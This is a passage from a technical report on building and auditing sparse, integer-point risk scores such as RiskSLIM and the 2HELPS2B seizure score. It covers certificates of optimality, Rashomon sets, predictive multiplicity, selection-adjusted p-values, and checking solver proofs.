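The doctors decided that the fifth feature wasn't worth the extra checking. With about 680 seizures in the data, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the difference between 0.801 and 0.745 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also much larger than the differences on the public datasets. The heuristics had to generate scores first and then discard those that broke a rule. Depending on the method, only 2% to 20% of the settings tried gave an acceptable score. Ustun and Rudin fitted 33,000 models for each heuristic, including those for cross-validation, compared with six for RiskSLIM.

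However, all of these heuristics started from lasso or ridge models. A swap search that applied the rules from the start might have come closer to the exact solution, so the seizure case is better evidence for building the rules into the search than for needing a proof of optimality.

### What hospitals found

Other researchers later validated 2HELPS2B on an independent group of patients. Doctors calculate the score from the first hour of recording, and hospitals can use it to decide how long to keep monitoring a patient. The recommended minimum is 1 hour of monitoring for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for any higher score.

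Many hospitals can't afford continuous monitoring and rely on routine recordings of 20 to 30 minutes. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 670 such recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Excluding 26 recordings that already showed a seizure, 12% of patients with a score of 1 had a seizure afterwards (26 of 218), the same figure as in the original table. All five patients with a score of 4 or more had one. Everyone who had a seizure within 24 hours had scored at least 1, and the best cut-off was 2.

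This is encouraging for a score built on different patients and longer recordings, but the exact match at 12% may be partly a coincidence, because Hsiao and colleagues counted convulsive seizures, whereas doctors developed continuous monitoring largely to catch seizures with no visible signs. Earlier seizures were also by far the most common source of points, present for 44% of recordings, and most of those patients were already taking medication to prevent more. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the EEG features than for the score as a whole.

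A smaller study tested whether the score is associated with recovery of consciousness. The score was optimised to predict seizures, so it has no certificate of optimality for this use. Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, followed 33 patients in Ecuador whose consciousness was still severely impaired more than 72 hours after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine patients with scores of 2 or more showed no improvement, compared with one of the 24 with lower scores. Five patients in each group died. The study was small and did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so its results are at most a reason to run a larger study.

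### Giving up the certificate for speed

FasterRisk, a later method, is faster than RiskSLIM but does not provide a certificate of optimality. It offers the developer many good scores instead of one. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) classes FasterRisk as approximate integer optimisation, while RiskSLIM solves a mixed-integer program.

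Having many scores is useful when requirements are hard to write down. A doctor may not think to forbid an awkward combination of features until it appears in a score, and can then pick another score. With RiskSLIM, the developer would add a constraint and solve again. But if none of the scores is good enough, FasterRisk can't show whether a better one exists.

Ustun and Rudin's benchmark predates FasterRisk, but the polished heuristic it tested gives some idea of how well a good approximate method can do. For an ordinary dataset with no special rules, an approximate method probably loses little accuracy. RiskSLIM is a safer choice when there are many rules, as in the seizure case, or when someone will ask whether the rules caused poor predictions.

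### Scores that maximise net benefit

RiskSLIM minimises the logistic loss, which depends on every predicted probability. A lender that refuses applicants with a default risk of 10% or more cares mostly about which side of 10% each applicant falls on. Net benefit measures this. With $n$ cases and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

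At a threshold of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so refusing nine good borrowers offsets the benefit of catching one defaulter. Suppose 70 of 1,000 applicants would default. A score that flags 50 of them and 180 good borrowers has a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Refusing nobody has a net benefit of 0, and refusing everybody has a net benefit of −0.033.

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) choose whole-number points to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits over several thresholds, minus an L0 penalty. They also choose a separate cut-off on the points for each threshold and take the risk in each band from the observed frequency, whereas RiskSLIM uses a fixed list of risks. This difference may explain their result on a breast-cancer dataset with only three features. RiskSLIM returned a score with no features, probably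 because even one point would have overstated their effects, while the new method reached an AUC of 0.66.

The optimisation problem becomes much larger because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every case at every threshold. With 112,500 borrowers and ten thresholds, that is more than a million variables. On several of the eight public datasets, the solver reached its 10-minute limit without proving that its solution was optimal. Chi and Birbil also provide a faster version based on simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, but this version cannot prove that its solution is optimal.

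They tested both versions on credit records, training on three quarters of 150,000 borrowers and testing on the rest. Net benefit here is an average over the ten thresholds:

| Method | Features | AUC | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and Birbil, integer program | 4 | 0.841 | 0.0115 |
| Chi and Birbil, simulated annealing | 2 | 0.836 | 0.0115 |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.814 | 0.0099 |
| Lasso | 3 | 0.838 | 0.0116 |
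| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.842 | 0.0116 |

The new scores beat RiskSLIM, but a three-feature lasso had at least as much net benefit as the methods designed to maximise it. Across the eight public datasets, the new method showed no statistically significant difference from the others in AUC or net benefit. It was significantly better calibrated than the lasso and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Optimising net benefit directly is sensible, but it hasn't yet clearly led to better decisions.

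### Reworking the Johns Hopkins fall-risk tool

Nurses use the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool to sort patients into low, moderate and high risk of falling. Experts chose the tool's points. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) used an integer program to choose new points based on hospital records.

The records don't show the true risk of most patients. If a patient received a targeted precaution, such as a bed alarm, and didn't fall, the precaution may have prevented a fall or may have been unnecessary. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore excluded 38,643 such admissions from the training data. In the remaining 8,348 admissions, they labelled patients who fell as high risk, and patients who neither fell nor received a targeted precaution as low risk.

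The program counted underestimating a patient's risk as three times as bad as overestimating it, and counted an error of two categories as worse than an error of one. It kept the old cut-offs so that wards wouldn't need new procedures, and it could not make any type of error more common in the training data than the old tool did. To give the solver a good start, the researchers first solved a smooth, convex version of the problem and rounded its weights. These are the results on held-out patients:

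| | Old tool | Rounded convex version | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients rated high (of 88) | 26 | 39 | 42 |
| High-risk patients rated low (of 88) | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Low-risk patients rated low (of 1,591) | 1,135 | 1,279 | 1,342 |

The share of high-risk patients that the tool rated as high risk rose from 29% to 48%. Most of that gain came from the convex version. The integer program identified only three more high-risk patients, though it also correctly rated another 63 low-risk patients as low risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues describe the integer program's solution as optimal, but a proof of optimality would apply only to their objective and labels.

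The labels are a bigger worry than the solver. Staff decide who gets precautions partly by judging who is likely to fall, quite possibly using the old tool. The "low-risk" group may therefore be patients whom staff judged safe, and the new points may partly reproduce that judgement. Testing only on the two clearest groups also makes the task easier than it would be on a ward. A clinician would also need to approve some of the new points. Altered awareness went from 1 point to 13, while a fall in the past six months went from 5 points to 1.

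### Boosted scores and language-model agents

Two other methods from 2026 are heuristics, with no proof of optimality. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds a score one rule at a time. Each rule is a single threshold, such as "age 60 or over", chosen to reduce the errors left by the earlier rules. If the procedure picks the same threshold more than once, it adds the points together. A feature can have several thresholds, so its effect doesn't have to be linear.

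On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, these scores had higher AUCs than AutoScore, an established tool for building points tables, and used an average of 17 rules, compared with AutoScore's 41. Seventeen rules is still a lot for someone to fill in by hand. The points in the heart-failure example are also decimals, such as 1.1 for smoking and 1.6 for age 70 or over. Turning them into small whole numbers would bring back the rounding problem.

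RiskSLIM can choose only among the columns it receives, so someone has to think of useful columns first. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues address this with AgentScore, a system in which language models propose rules, which may involve ratios, changes over time or short "and/or" combinations. Ordinary code then tests the rules on patient data, removes redundant ones and assembles a checklist in which each rule counts one point. The language models don't score patients or decide which rules stay.

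One of its checklists predicts deaths among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point each for a large decline in lung function, lung function at or below 50% of the predicted level, lung function at or below 30%, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% rule and so gets two points, which makes the weights unequal in practice even though each rule counts once.

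Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report that AgentScore had higher AUCs than existing score-building methods across eight clinical tasks, and than established guideline scores on two more. Better candidate rules may well improve a score more than a better search through poor ones. Language models could also propose the rules and an exact solver could choose among them. The solver's certificate would then cover only the choice among the proposed rules, so the models could still have missed a better one.

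## Checking for other models that fit almost as well

A certificate of optimality rules out better models, but it doesn't show how much worse the others are. The best five-feature model may be only slightly better than the next, which may use different features and give some people a different prediction. These near-best models make up the Rashomon set, discussed earlier as a reason to expect good simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

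### Collecting the near-ties

A tiny change to one weight gives a new model, so the number of near-best linear models is infinite. Liu and Lodi therefore count supports instead. Write $V(S)$ for the lowest objective that a model can reach using only the features in $S$, and $V^*$ for the lowest objective of all. With a budget of $k$ features and a margin $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\{S : |S|\le k,\;\; V(S)\le(1+\epsilon)V^*\}.$$

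Branch and bound can collect the whole set with a looser pruning rule. The solver discards a group of supports only if the group's lower bound is above $(1+\epsilon)$ times the best objective found so far, and it saves every support it finds at or below this threshold. Whenever it finds a better model, the threshold falls and it drops the saved supports that no longer qualify. When the search ends, the list contains every support whose objective is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the optimum.

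The three-feature example with penalties shows the effect. Its best model uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and has an objective of 0.291. The groups that exclude $x_1$ or $x_2$ have lower bounds of 0.399 and 0.401. With a 10% margin, the threshold is 0.320, so the solver can still discard both groups. With a 50% margin, the threshold is 0.436, so the solver has to split them further, although their best model, $x_3$ alone, is above the threshold at 0.445. The support with all three features qualifies at this margin, with an objective of 0.378.

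When features overlap heavily, the set of supports within the margin can be too large to store. Liu and Lodi then keep only the best $N$ supports and discard any group whose bound is above the $N$th best objective so far. If the full set has at most $N$ supports, the solver still certifies that it found them all. Otherwise, it certifies that the saved supports are the $N$ best but does not determine how many others are within the margin.

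A large set may contain few real alternatives. When the number of features is capped but not penalised, adding a feature never raises $V(S)$. If a nine-feature support out of 1,000 candidates is within the margin, so are all 991 supports that add a tenth feature to it, however useless that feature is. An L0 penalty removes many of these supports.

A percentage margin can be wider than it sounds. In the Medicare example, a model with no features, which gives everyone the same predicted risk, had an average loss of 0.180, and a sparse model had 0.165. A margin of 10% above the sparse model's loss extends to 0.1815, so the model with no features would count as nearly best. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, suggest a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in use. A developer can estimate that width from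 the uncertainty in performance on new cases.

Some researchers measure the margin from any satisfactory model, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) does. This needs no exact solver, but if the reference model is mediocre, the set of models within the margin will include other mediocre models. Measuring from a proved optimum avoids this.

### Feature 599 and feature 600

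Liu and Lodi tried their method on simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. Ten features affected the outcome, numbered 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. With at most ten features per model and a 10% margin, they saved the best 1,000 models. The features these models used most matched the true ones, except that feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests they are nearly interchangeable.

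A proof of optimality can't prevent this, because noise sometimes makes a neighbour fit better than the true feature. The risk is easy to calculate for squared loss with one true feature and one neighbour. Scale both to unit length, and let $\rho$ be their correlation, $b$ the true weight and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the noise. The neighbour fits better with a probability of about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{b}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}\right),$$

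where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.9 and a true weight of three noise standard deviations, the best one-feature model uses the wrong feature in about 25% of datasets. Four times as many cases would double $b/\tau$ and reduce this to 9%.

Liu and Lodi summarise the saved models in two ways. One is support frequency, the share of saved supports that include a feature. A value near 1 means almost every good model uses the feature, while an intermediate value may mean the feature has a substitute. It is best to calculate the frequency for groups of similar features as well. If half the models used 599 and the other half used 600, each would look optional, even though every model used one of them.

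Model reliance measures how much a model's average loss rises if its contribution from feature $j$ disappears:

$$R_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(s_i-\beta_jx_{ij})}\right)-\log\left(1+e^{-y_is_i}\right)\right].$$

The lowest and highest $R_j$ across the saved models show how little and how much the feature can matter. If the lowest value is well above zero, every saved model depends on the feature. $R_j$ is computed with the other weights fixed, so it overstates how much worse a model would do if it were refitted without the feature, because refitting would let another feature take its place.

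Models that predict equally well can differ greatly in how much they rely on a given feature. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) scrambled one feature at a time in the FICO credit data. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit people had used raised the loss of a logistic regression (AUC 0.801) by 23%, but made no difference to the loss of a two-layer additive model (AUC 0.806). A lender who used the logistic regression to argue that this feature is essential for predicting default would be wrong.

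### When good models disagree about a person

Models with different features may still give everyone the same prediction. When they don't, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues start from the classifier with the lowest error and consider every classifier whose error is within a tolerance of it. They define two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of these classifiers.
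- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when a single one of them replaces the original.

Their toy example has the same structure as the blood-type example earlier in this report. Take 100 transfusions, 25 for each combination of donor and patient type, where the transfusion fails if the types differ. A linear classifier that uses only the two types must get at least one combination wrong. Four classifiers each get a different combination wrong and the other three right, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But in every case, one of the four predicts differently from the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

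To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues solve a mixed-integer program for each person that finds the most accurate linear classifier reversing that person's prediction. On COMPAS records of 5,380 people, the best classifier got 32.7% of its training cases wrong. Allowing one more percentage point of error gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

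When they instead compared 1,100 logistic regressions with different lasso and ridge penalties, the COMPAS ambiguity appeared to be only 10%. An informal search can therefore reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) criticises the exact programs as slow and limited to linear classifiers, though the second criticism doesn't matter here. The classifiers had no limit on the number of features, so a short points table might show less ambiguity.

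Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended the measures to risk estimates. They counted a person if the estimate could move by at least 20 percentage points, again with a tolerance of 1%:

| Predicting | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

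Almost every apnoea patient had some near-best model that changed their predicted risk by 20 points, but no single model changed it that much for more than 1.2% of patients. Ambiguity measures the worst case for each person separately, so it can greatly overstate the effect of a hospital switching models. It is more relevant to someone contesting their own score.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much more agreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and built 78 alternative models with whole-number points. The weights varied widely, but two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. By their formula, 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time. Most disagreements were about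 people close to the cut-off.

This is compatible with the COMPAS results. Singh and Castillo looked at the models their solver happened to save, while Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse each prediction. The Catalan models also had to satisfy extra rules, such as never raising the score for progress in rehabilitation, which probably reduced the disagreement between them. The solver did not prove optimality within its time limit, and Singh and Castillo leave open whether other acceptable models could reverse more predictions.

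### Whether another sample would give the same model

A Rashomon set keeps the data fixed and varies the model. A feature could be in every saved model because of a few unusual patients and in none of them if the hospital collected a new sample. The bootstrap, which Riley and colleagues used to check penalties, can also test for this:

1. Draw $n$ cases at random, with replacement, from the training data. If patients have several records, draw patients instead of records.
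2. Repeat the entire fit on the new sample, including the tuning of $k$ and $\lambda_2$. Keep all copies of a case in the same cross-validation fold.
3. Record the support, the weights and the predicted risk of every person in the original data.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times.
5. Calculate how often each feature appears, how often each group of near-twins appears, how often the exact original support returns, and how much each person's risk varies.

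An exact solver makes the results easier to interpret. With a heuristic, the support may change only because the search got stuck somewhere else.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a related method by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, which finds features that recur across perturbed samples and different strengths of regularisation. Rudin and colleagues recommend also collecting a Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample, so that a feature's importance reflects many good models and many possible datasets. They report that this identifies important features more accurately than other approaches, though some of them helped to develop it. Collecting these sets multiplies the computing time, so the ordinary bootstrap may be the only practical option for a large problem.

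### Why ordinary p-values fail after selection

Statistical software usually prints a p-value beside each weight. This is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true weight were zero, and it is valid only if the analyst chose the feature before seeing the outcomes. A solver doesn't meet this condition, because it chooses features that fit those outcomes well.

Suppose again that none of 100 uncorrelated features is related to the outcome. On average, five will have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and a solver with a budget of five will pick the five with the smallest p-values. All five will be "significant" in about 56% of datasets, and the smallest p-value will typically be about 0.007. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because unrelated features produce small p-values equally often in samples of any size. Ordinary confidence intervals fail too, because selection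 exaggerates the estimates at their centre. With correlated features, an exact solver can make this slightly worse by finding combinations that fit well by chance and that a heuristic would miss.

The simplest remedy is to choose the features on half of the cases and calculate the p-values on the other half, using ordinary regression without a ridge penalty. Each step then has only half the data, and a valid p-value doesn't show that the solver chose the right one of two closely correlated features. If it chose feature 599 when the outcome depends on feature 600, the p-value for feature 599 may still be tiny.

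Bootstrap frequencies cannot replace this test, because a worthless feature can be selected in most resamples. Of the 100 worthless features, the one whose estimate is furthest from zero is typically about 2.7 standard errors away. Its resampled estimates centre on that value instead of zero, so it passes a threshold of 2 standard errors in about three quarters of the resamples.

### Room to choose, or an arbitrary choice

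Rudin and colleagues see a large Rashomon set mainly as an opportunity. As with FasterRisk's list of scores, users can look through it for a model that is fairer or easier to use, without the developer having to solve the problem again. In a small demonstration on the DOROTHEA molecule data, Liu and Lodi scanned 1,000 saved models for the one with the highest AUC. When a model is selected for its AUC or fairness, that measure will look better than it is until the developer checks it on new cases.

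Other researchers are more worried about the person being judged. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) warns that an arbitrary choice between good models could restrict a student's educational opportunities without justification. Adding a second criterion may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 models were within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

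Each view seems right for a different kind of choice. A hospital that picks the model with the cheapest blood tests has a reason most patients could accept. But a training loss that is lower by 0.001 is a poor reason to keep someone in prison when an equally good model would recommend release.

For punitive decisions, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the good models. In their test, this wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for a typical single model. But it also missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, barely changed (70.6% against 70.0%). A single model with a higher cut-off might have produced similar results. The stronger argument for the policy is that it gives people the benefit of the doubt without making them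 appeal.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement itself, with three methods that can be combined:

- Pairwise reconciliation finds the two models that disagree most and checks which predicts worse where they disagree. It then moves that model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the error falls on validation data.
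- Local patching corrects a model that is consistently too high or too low for similar cases.
- Outlier correction changes outcomes that the good models confidently contradict.

They tested these on 25 models, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. On COMPAS data, pairwise reconciliation alone cut the rate of disagreement by 99.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.7% relative to averaging the models. On the other three datasets, it cut disagreement by 91% to 99.7% and accuracy rose slightly.

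However, agreement between the models doesn't show that their predictions are right, since the method pushes them towards their average. Outlier correction is also risky when outcomes are noisy. A low-risk patient can have a stroke without any error in the data, and changing that outcome would make the risk look lower than it is. For a points table, the corrected predictions also no longer equal a sum of points. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the corrected predictions, but several sparse models might do that equally well.

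Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention the simpler option of making no prediction when good models conflict and leaving the decision to a human expert. This suits a sparse model well, provided the expert has information the models lack and there are few enough conflicts to review.

### What to report

Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report multiplicity as routinely as they report test error. For a sparse linear model, a useful report would include:

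- the margin, why the developer chose it, and whether a model with no features falls within it;
- the number of supports in the Rashomon set, and whether the solver certified the whole set or only the best $N$;
- support frequencies and ranges of model reliance, with near-twins grouped together;
- ambiguity and discrepancy at the cut-off that the decision uses, for everyone and for each relevant group;
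- how often the features and the full support returned in the bootstrap;
- the reason for choosing the final model, and its performance on cases that played no part in the choice.

If the solver stopped early, the developer should give bounds on ambiguity and discrepancy instead of single figures. People should also be told if the decision about them depends on the choice of model, and be given the range of risks that the good models predicted for them, because this dependence is a strong reason to ask for a human review.

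## Auditing the model and its proof of optimality

An auditor can check most of what matters in a sparse linear model without a proof of optimality. The proof adds only that no other model within the stated limits has a lower objective value. The auditor then has to decide whether to believe the proof and what follows from it.

### Checks that need no proof

Suppose a lender gives an auditor a five-feature score, its training data and a year of later decisions. The auditor can read the weights and question any that have a surprising sign, trace each input back to a record, and redo the arithmetic for a sample of applicants. These checks work equally well whether the score came from an exact solver, a lasso or a panel of experts.

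Calibration by group is probably the check most likely to reveal serious harm. Justin and colleagues give the example of a model that underestimates illness in socially disadvantaged people, who then miss out on treatment more often than others. Good overall calibration can hide this. Suppose a table lists a 27% risk for some score, and exactly 27% of the 2,000 patients with that score (540) have the event. If 200 of those patients belong to a minority, about 54 of them should have the event, give or take 6. If 70 do, the table probably understates the minority's risk.

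### Recorded and unrecorded choices

One argument for a certificate is that the model then follows from a stated objective rather than an analyst's unrecorded choices. Ustun and Rudin describe how developers usually build risk scores by combining several heuristics, then adjusting the result by hand if it breaks a requirement. With an exact solver, the requirements become written constraints. A second team with the same data and the same written problem should reach the same objective value, whichever exact solver it uses. A heuristic result can be reproducible too, but only if the developer kept the code, the software version and any random seed.

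A certificate of optimality covers the search but not the choices that come before it. An analyst who tries three definitions of default, four lists of candidate features and five values of $\lambda_0$ gets 60 models. Each can have a valid certificate, and the analyst can present whichever they like. Auditors should therefore ask for a specification dated before the first run and a log of every run after it. A second team may also find a different model with the same objective, since near-ties are common.

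### Blaming the constraints

A certificate can also help to trace poor performance to the constraints, as in the hospital example at the start of this report. Without one, a developer can overestimate the constraints' effect, as Ustun and Rudin's seizure data show. Giving every patient the average risk of 12.5% produces a logistic loss of 0.377. Logistic regression with 29 features and none of the doctors' rules lowered the loss to 0.272, while the certified four-feature score lowered it to 0.293. The rules and the whole-number points together therefore raised the loss by about 0.021, a fifth of logistic regression's improvement over the average-risk prediction. The best heuristic score that obeyed the rules had a loss of 0.308. A developer with only that score would have estimated the increase at 0.036, about 70% too high, and might have advised the doctors to give up a rule that had little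 effect on the loss.

This reasoning works only if the model performs about as well on new cases as on the training data. The seizure score did, with an AUC of 0.806 in training and 0.801 in cross-validation. The certificate also covers the loss, not the AUC, so another score within the rules could rank patients better despite a slightly higher loss. Relaxing the rules can remove only part of the shortfall, since even the 29-feature model had an AUC of only 0.844. The rest comes from the data or from the additive form of the model.

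When the optimality gap is large, the developer can't tell whether a model performs poorly because of its constraints or because the solver hasn't found the best model. RiskSLIM's spam score had a loss of 0.349 and a gap of 27.8%, so a score with a loss as low as 0.252 might exist under the same constraints.

### Putting a price on a rule

A developer can measure how much a rule worsens the optimal value by solving the same problem with and without the rule and comparing the two optima. In an invented example, 7% of a lender's borrowers default, and a model with no features has an average loss of 0.254. The lender wants to know how much the loss would rise if it stopped using postcodes, so the developer solves the problem once with postcode among the candidate features and once without it, keeping everything else the same.

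Write $V$ for the best objective found and $V_{\min}$ for the proved lower bound, with a label for each run. The price must lie in this range:

$$\max\left(0,\; V_{\min}^{\text{rule}} - V^{\text{free}}\right) \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; V^{\text{rule}} - V_{\min}^{\text{free}}.$$

It can't be negative, because every model that obeys the rule is also available without it. Here are three ways the runs could end:

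| Invented case | Postcode allowed: best, bound | Postcode banned: best, bound | Price of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs finish | 0.2100, 0.2100 | 0.2130, 0.2130 | 0.0030 |
| Both stop early | 0.2100, 0.2060 | 0.2130, 0.2090 | 0 to 0.0070 |
| Only the banned run gets close | 0.2100, 0.2060 | 0.2130, 0.2125 | 0.0025 to 0.0070 |

If both runs finish, the ban worsens the objective by 0.0030, or 7% of the model's improvement over having no features. If both stop early, the comparison is inconclusive, even though each gap is only 1.9%: the ban might have no effect, or it might worsen the objective by more than twice the difference between the best models found. The last row shows which run to give extra computing time. The developer needs a good lower bound for the run with the rule to prove that the rule worsens the objective, and one for the run without it to prove that the effect is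 small.

Heuristics give no such range. They might find 0.2145 with postcode and 0.2130 without it, which would make banning postcode appear to improve the fit.

The increase in the optimal objective from excluding postcode already allows for substitutes, because the solver can replace postcode with another feature. The increases from separate rules therefore can't simply be added together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that excluding postcode raises the objective by 0.003 and excluding neighbourhood income raises it by 0.001. Excluding both could raise it by 0.012 if each feature was able to substitute for the other.

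The effect of each constraint is measured here in training loss, and a rule can perform differently on new cases. For example, allowing the seizure score a fifth feature improved its AUC but worsened its calibration. A lender would also want to know how much money a constraint would cost or how many more applicants would be wrongly refused, which requires a test on later borrowers.

### What the proof leaves out

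The proof applies to one set of training data, one list of candidate features, one loss, and particular values of $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_2$, $k$ and $M$. Readers can easily overlook $M$. Liu and Lodi used $M=2$ in their simulations and $M=10$ on real data, so their certificates don't cover models with larger weights.

After a small correction to the data, a certificate of optimality still gives a bound, but a looser one. Suppose every score lies between −5 and 5, and one of 10,000 outcomes is wrong. Correcting it changes the logistic loss on that case by at most 5, and the average loss by at most 0.0005, whatever the model. The model that was optimal on the old data therefore has an average loss within 0.001 of the best possible on the corrected data.

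If 2% of the outcomes are wrong, the same argument guarantees only that the model is within 0.2 of the best. The lender's whole objective was about 0.21, so the certificate then guarantees almost nothing about the model that correct labels would have produced. Errors on that scale, which running the solver longer can't reduce, are plausible when a court uses arrests as a proxy for crimes or a hospital uses past spending as a proxy for illness.

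The proof also applies only to the data used to fit the model. It can't show that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, that the model will be accurate for them, or that changing a feature would change anyone's risk.

### Checking the proof independently

A lender's statement that its solver reported a gap of zero is weak evidence, because the auditor has to trust the solver. A better audit checks the result without it. For a sparse model with an L0 penalty, this takes four steps:

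1. Recompute the objective of the final model from the data.
2. Confirm that the model obeys every constraint, including $k$ and $M$.
3. Check that the groups of supports the solver discarded, together with any it solved completely, cover every possible support.
4. Recompute the lower bound of each group and confirm that it isn't below the final model's objective, apart from any stated tolerance.

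The three-feature example with penalties has three final groups: $x_1$ excluded; $x_1$ included and $x_2$ excluded; and both included. To check coverage, the auditor merges pairs of groups that differ only in whether they include one feature. The last two merge into "$x_1$ included", which merges with "$x_1$ excluded" to give all supports. If any group were missing, the merging would stop before reaching all supports. When screening removes feature $j$, it discards the group "feature $j$ included", so the auditor must include that group in the check, and the group needs its own bound.

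To recompute a bound, the auditor uses the list $r$ that the solver supplied for the group. For "$x_1$ excluded" the list was $(0.49, 0.14, -0.45)$, with $y=(1,1,0)$. The first two terms of the bound are

$$\sum_i r_iy_i-\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2 = 0.63-0.2311 = 0.3989.$$

The remaining features, $x_2$ and $x_3$, have $q$ values of 0.14 and 0.13995. For each, $q^2/(4\lambda_2)$ is below $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, so neither reduces the bound. The bound is 0.3989, well above the best model's 0.291, so the solver correctly discarded the group.

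Any list gives a valid bound, but the solver has to save the ones it used. The search on Liu and Lodi's hardest problem, which had 500 cases, involved 3.76 million groups. It split about half of them and kept the rest as final groups. Storing a list of 500 numbers for each of the 1.9 million final groups would take about 7.5 gigabytes. Recomputing the bounds would take roughly 470 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Their problem with 16,000 cases needed far fewer groups, so its lists would take only about 250 megabytes.

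Another test can refute the proof but not confirm it. If anyone, by any method, finds a model that satisfies the constraints and has an objective value below the claimed lower bound, the proof is wrong. Running a good swap search for an hour is a quick way to look for such a model.

### Rounding errors and solver bugs

Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is small enough. This can matter a lot when $M$ is large. Suppose a solver counts any switch value up to 0.000001 as off. With $M=1{,}000{,}000$, the model can then give a feature that is "off" a weight of 1 without adding $\lambda_0$ to the objective. With $M=10$, the largest such weight is 0.00001. The auditor can catch this by setting the supposedly unused weights to exactly zero and recomputing the objective.

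A solver's tolerance can also be larger than the penalty on a feature. RiskSLIM used $\lambda_0=0.000001$, and its seizure score had a loss of 0.293. If a solver stopped at a gap of 0.01% on that problem, the optimal value could still be lower by about 0.00003, which is as much as the penalty on 29 features. The solver's certificate therefore couldn't show that the score used the fewest features among scores with the same loss.

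Programming errors are harder to detect. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes bugs that make solvers return "optimal" solutions that break a constraint or aren't optimal. SCIP, an open-source solver, has more than a million lines of code. In one case, a user reported a wrong answer that appeared only under unusual settings, and the issue stayed unresolved for over three years. The cause was an error in a routine that simplifies problems before the search. In a small version of the problem, the routine calculated the largest possible value of part of a constraint as 153,600 instead of 313,600.

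Hoen and colleagues found the faulty routine with a tool that repeatedly simplifies a problem while checking that the solver still fails on it. The tool reduced another failing problem from 3,117 variables to seven in 48 minutes. Early versions helped with 24 of the 51 bug fixes that SCIP's developers documented over several releases. These fixes are encouraging for SCIP, but they also show that mature solvers can return wrong answers in practice.

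### Proof logs

The strongest safeguard is for the solver to output a proof log, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual competition for logical satisfiability solvers has required proof logs for about a decade. Integer programming also has a checkable format, VIPR, but its use is newer and less routine.

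*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the first version of SCIP that lets users solve integer programs with no numerical tolerances and log the proof. The log states the problem in exact arithmetic, gives the solution and its bounds, and then derives the bounds with three kinds of argument:

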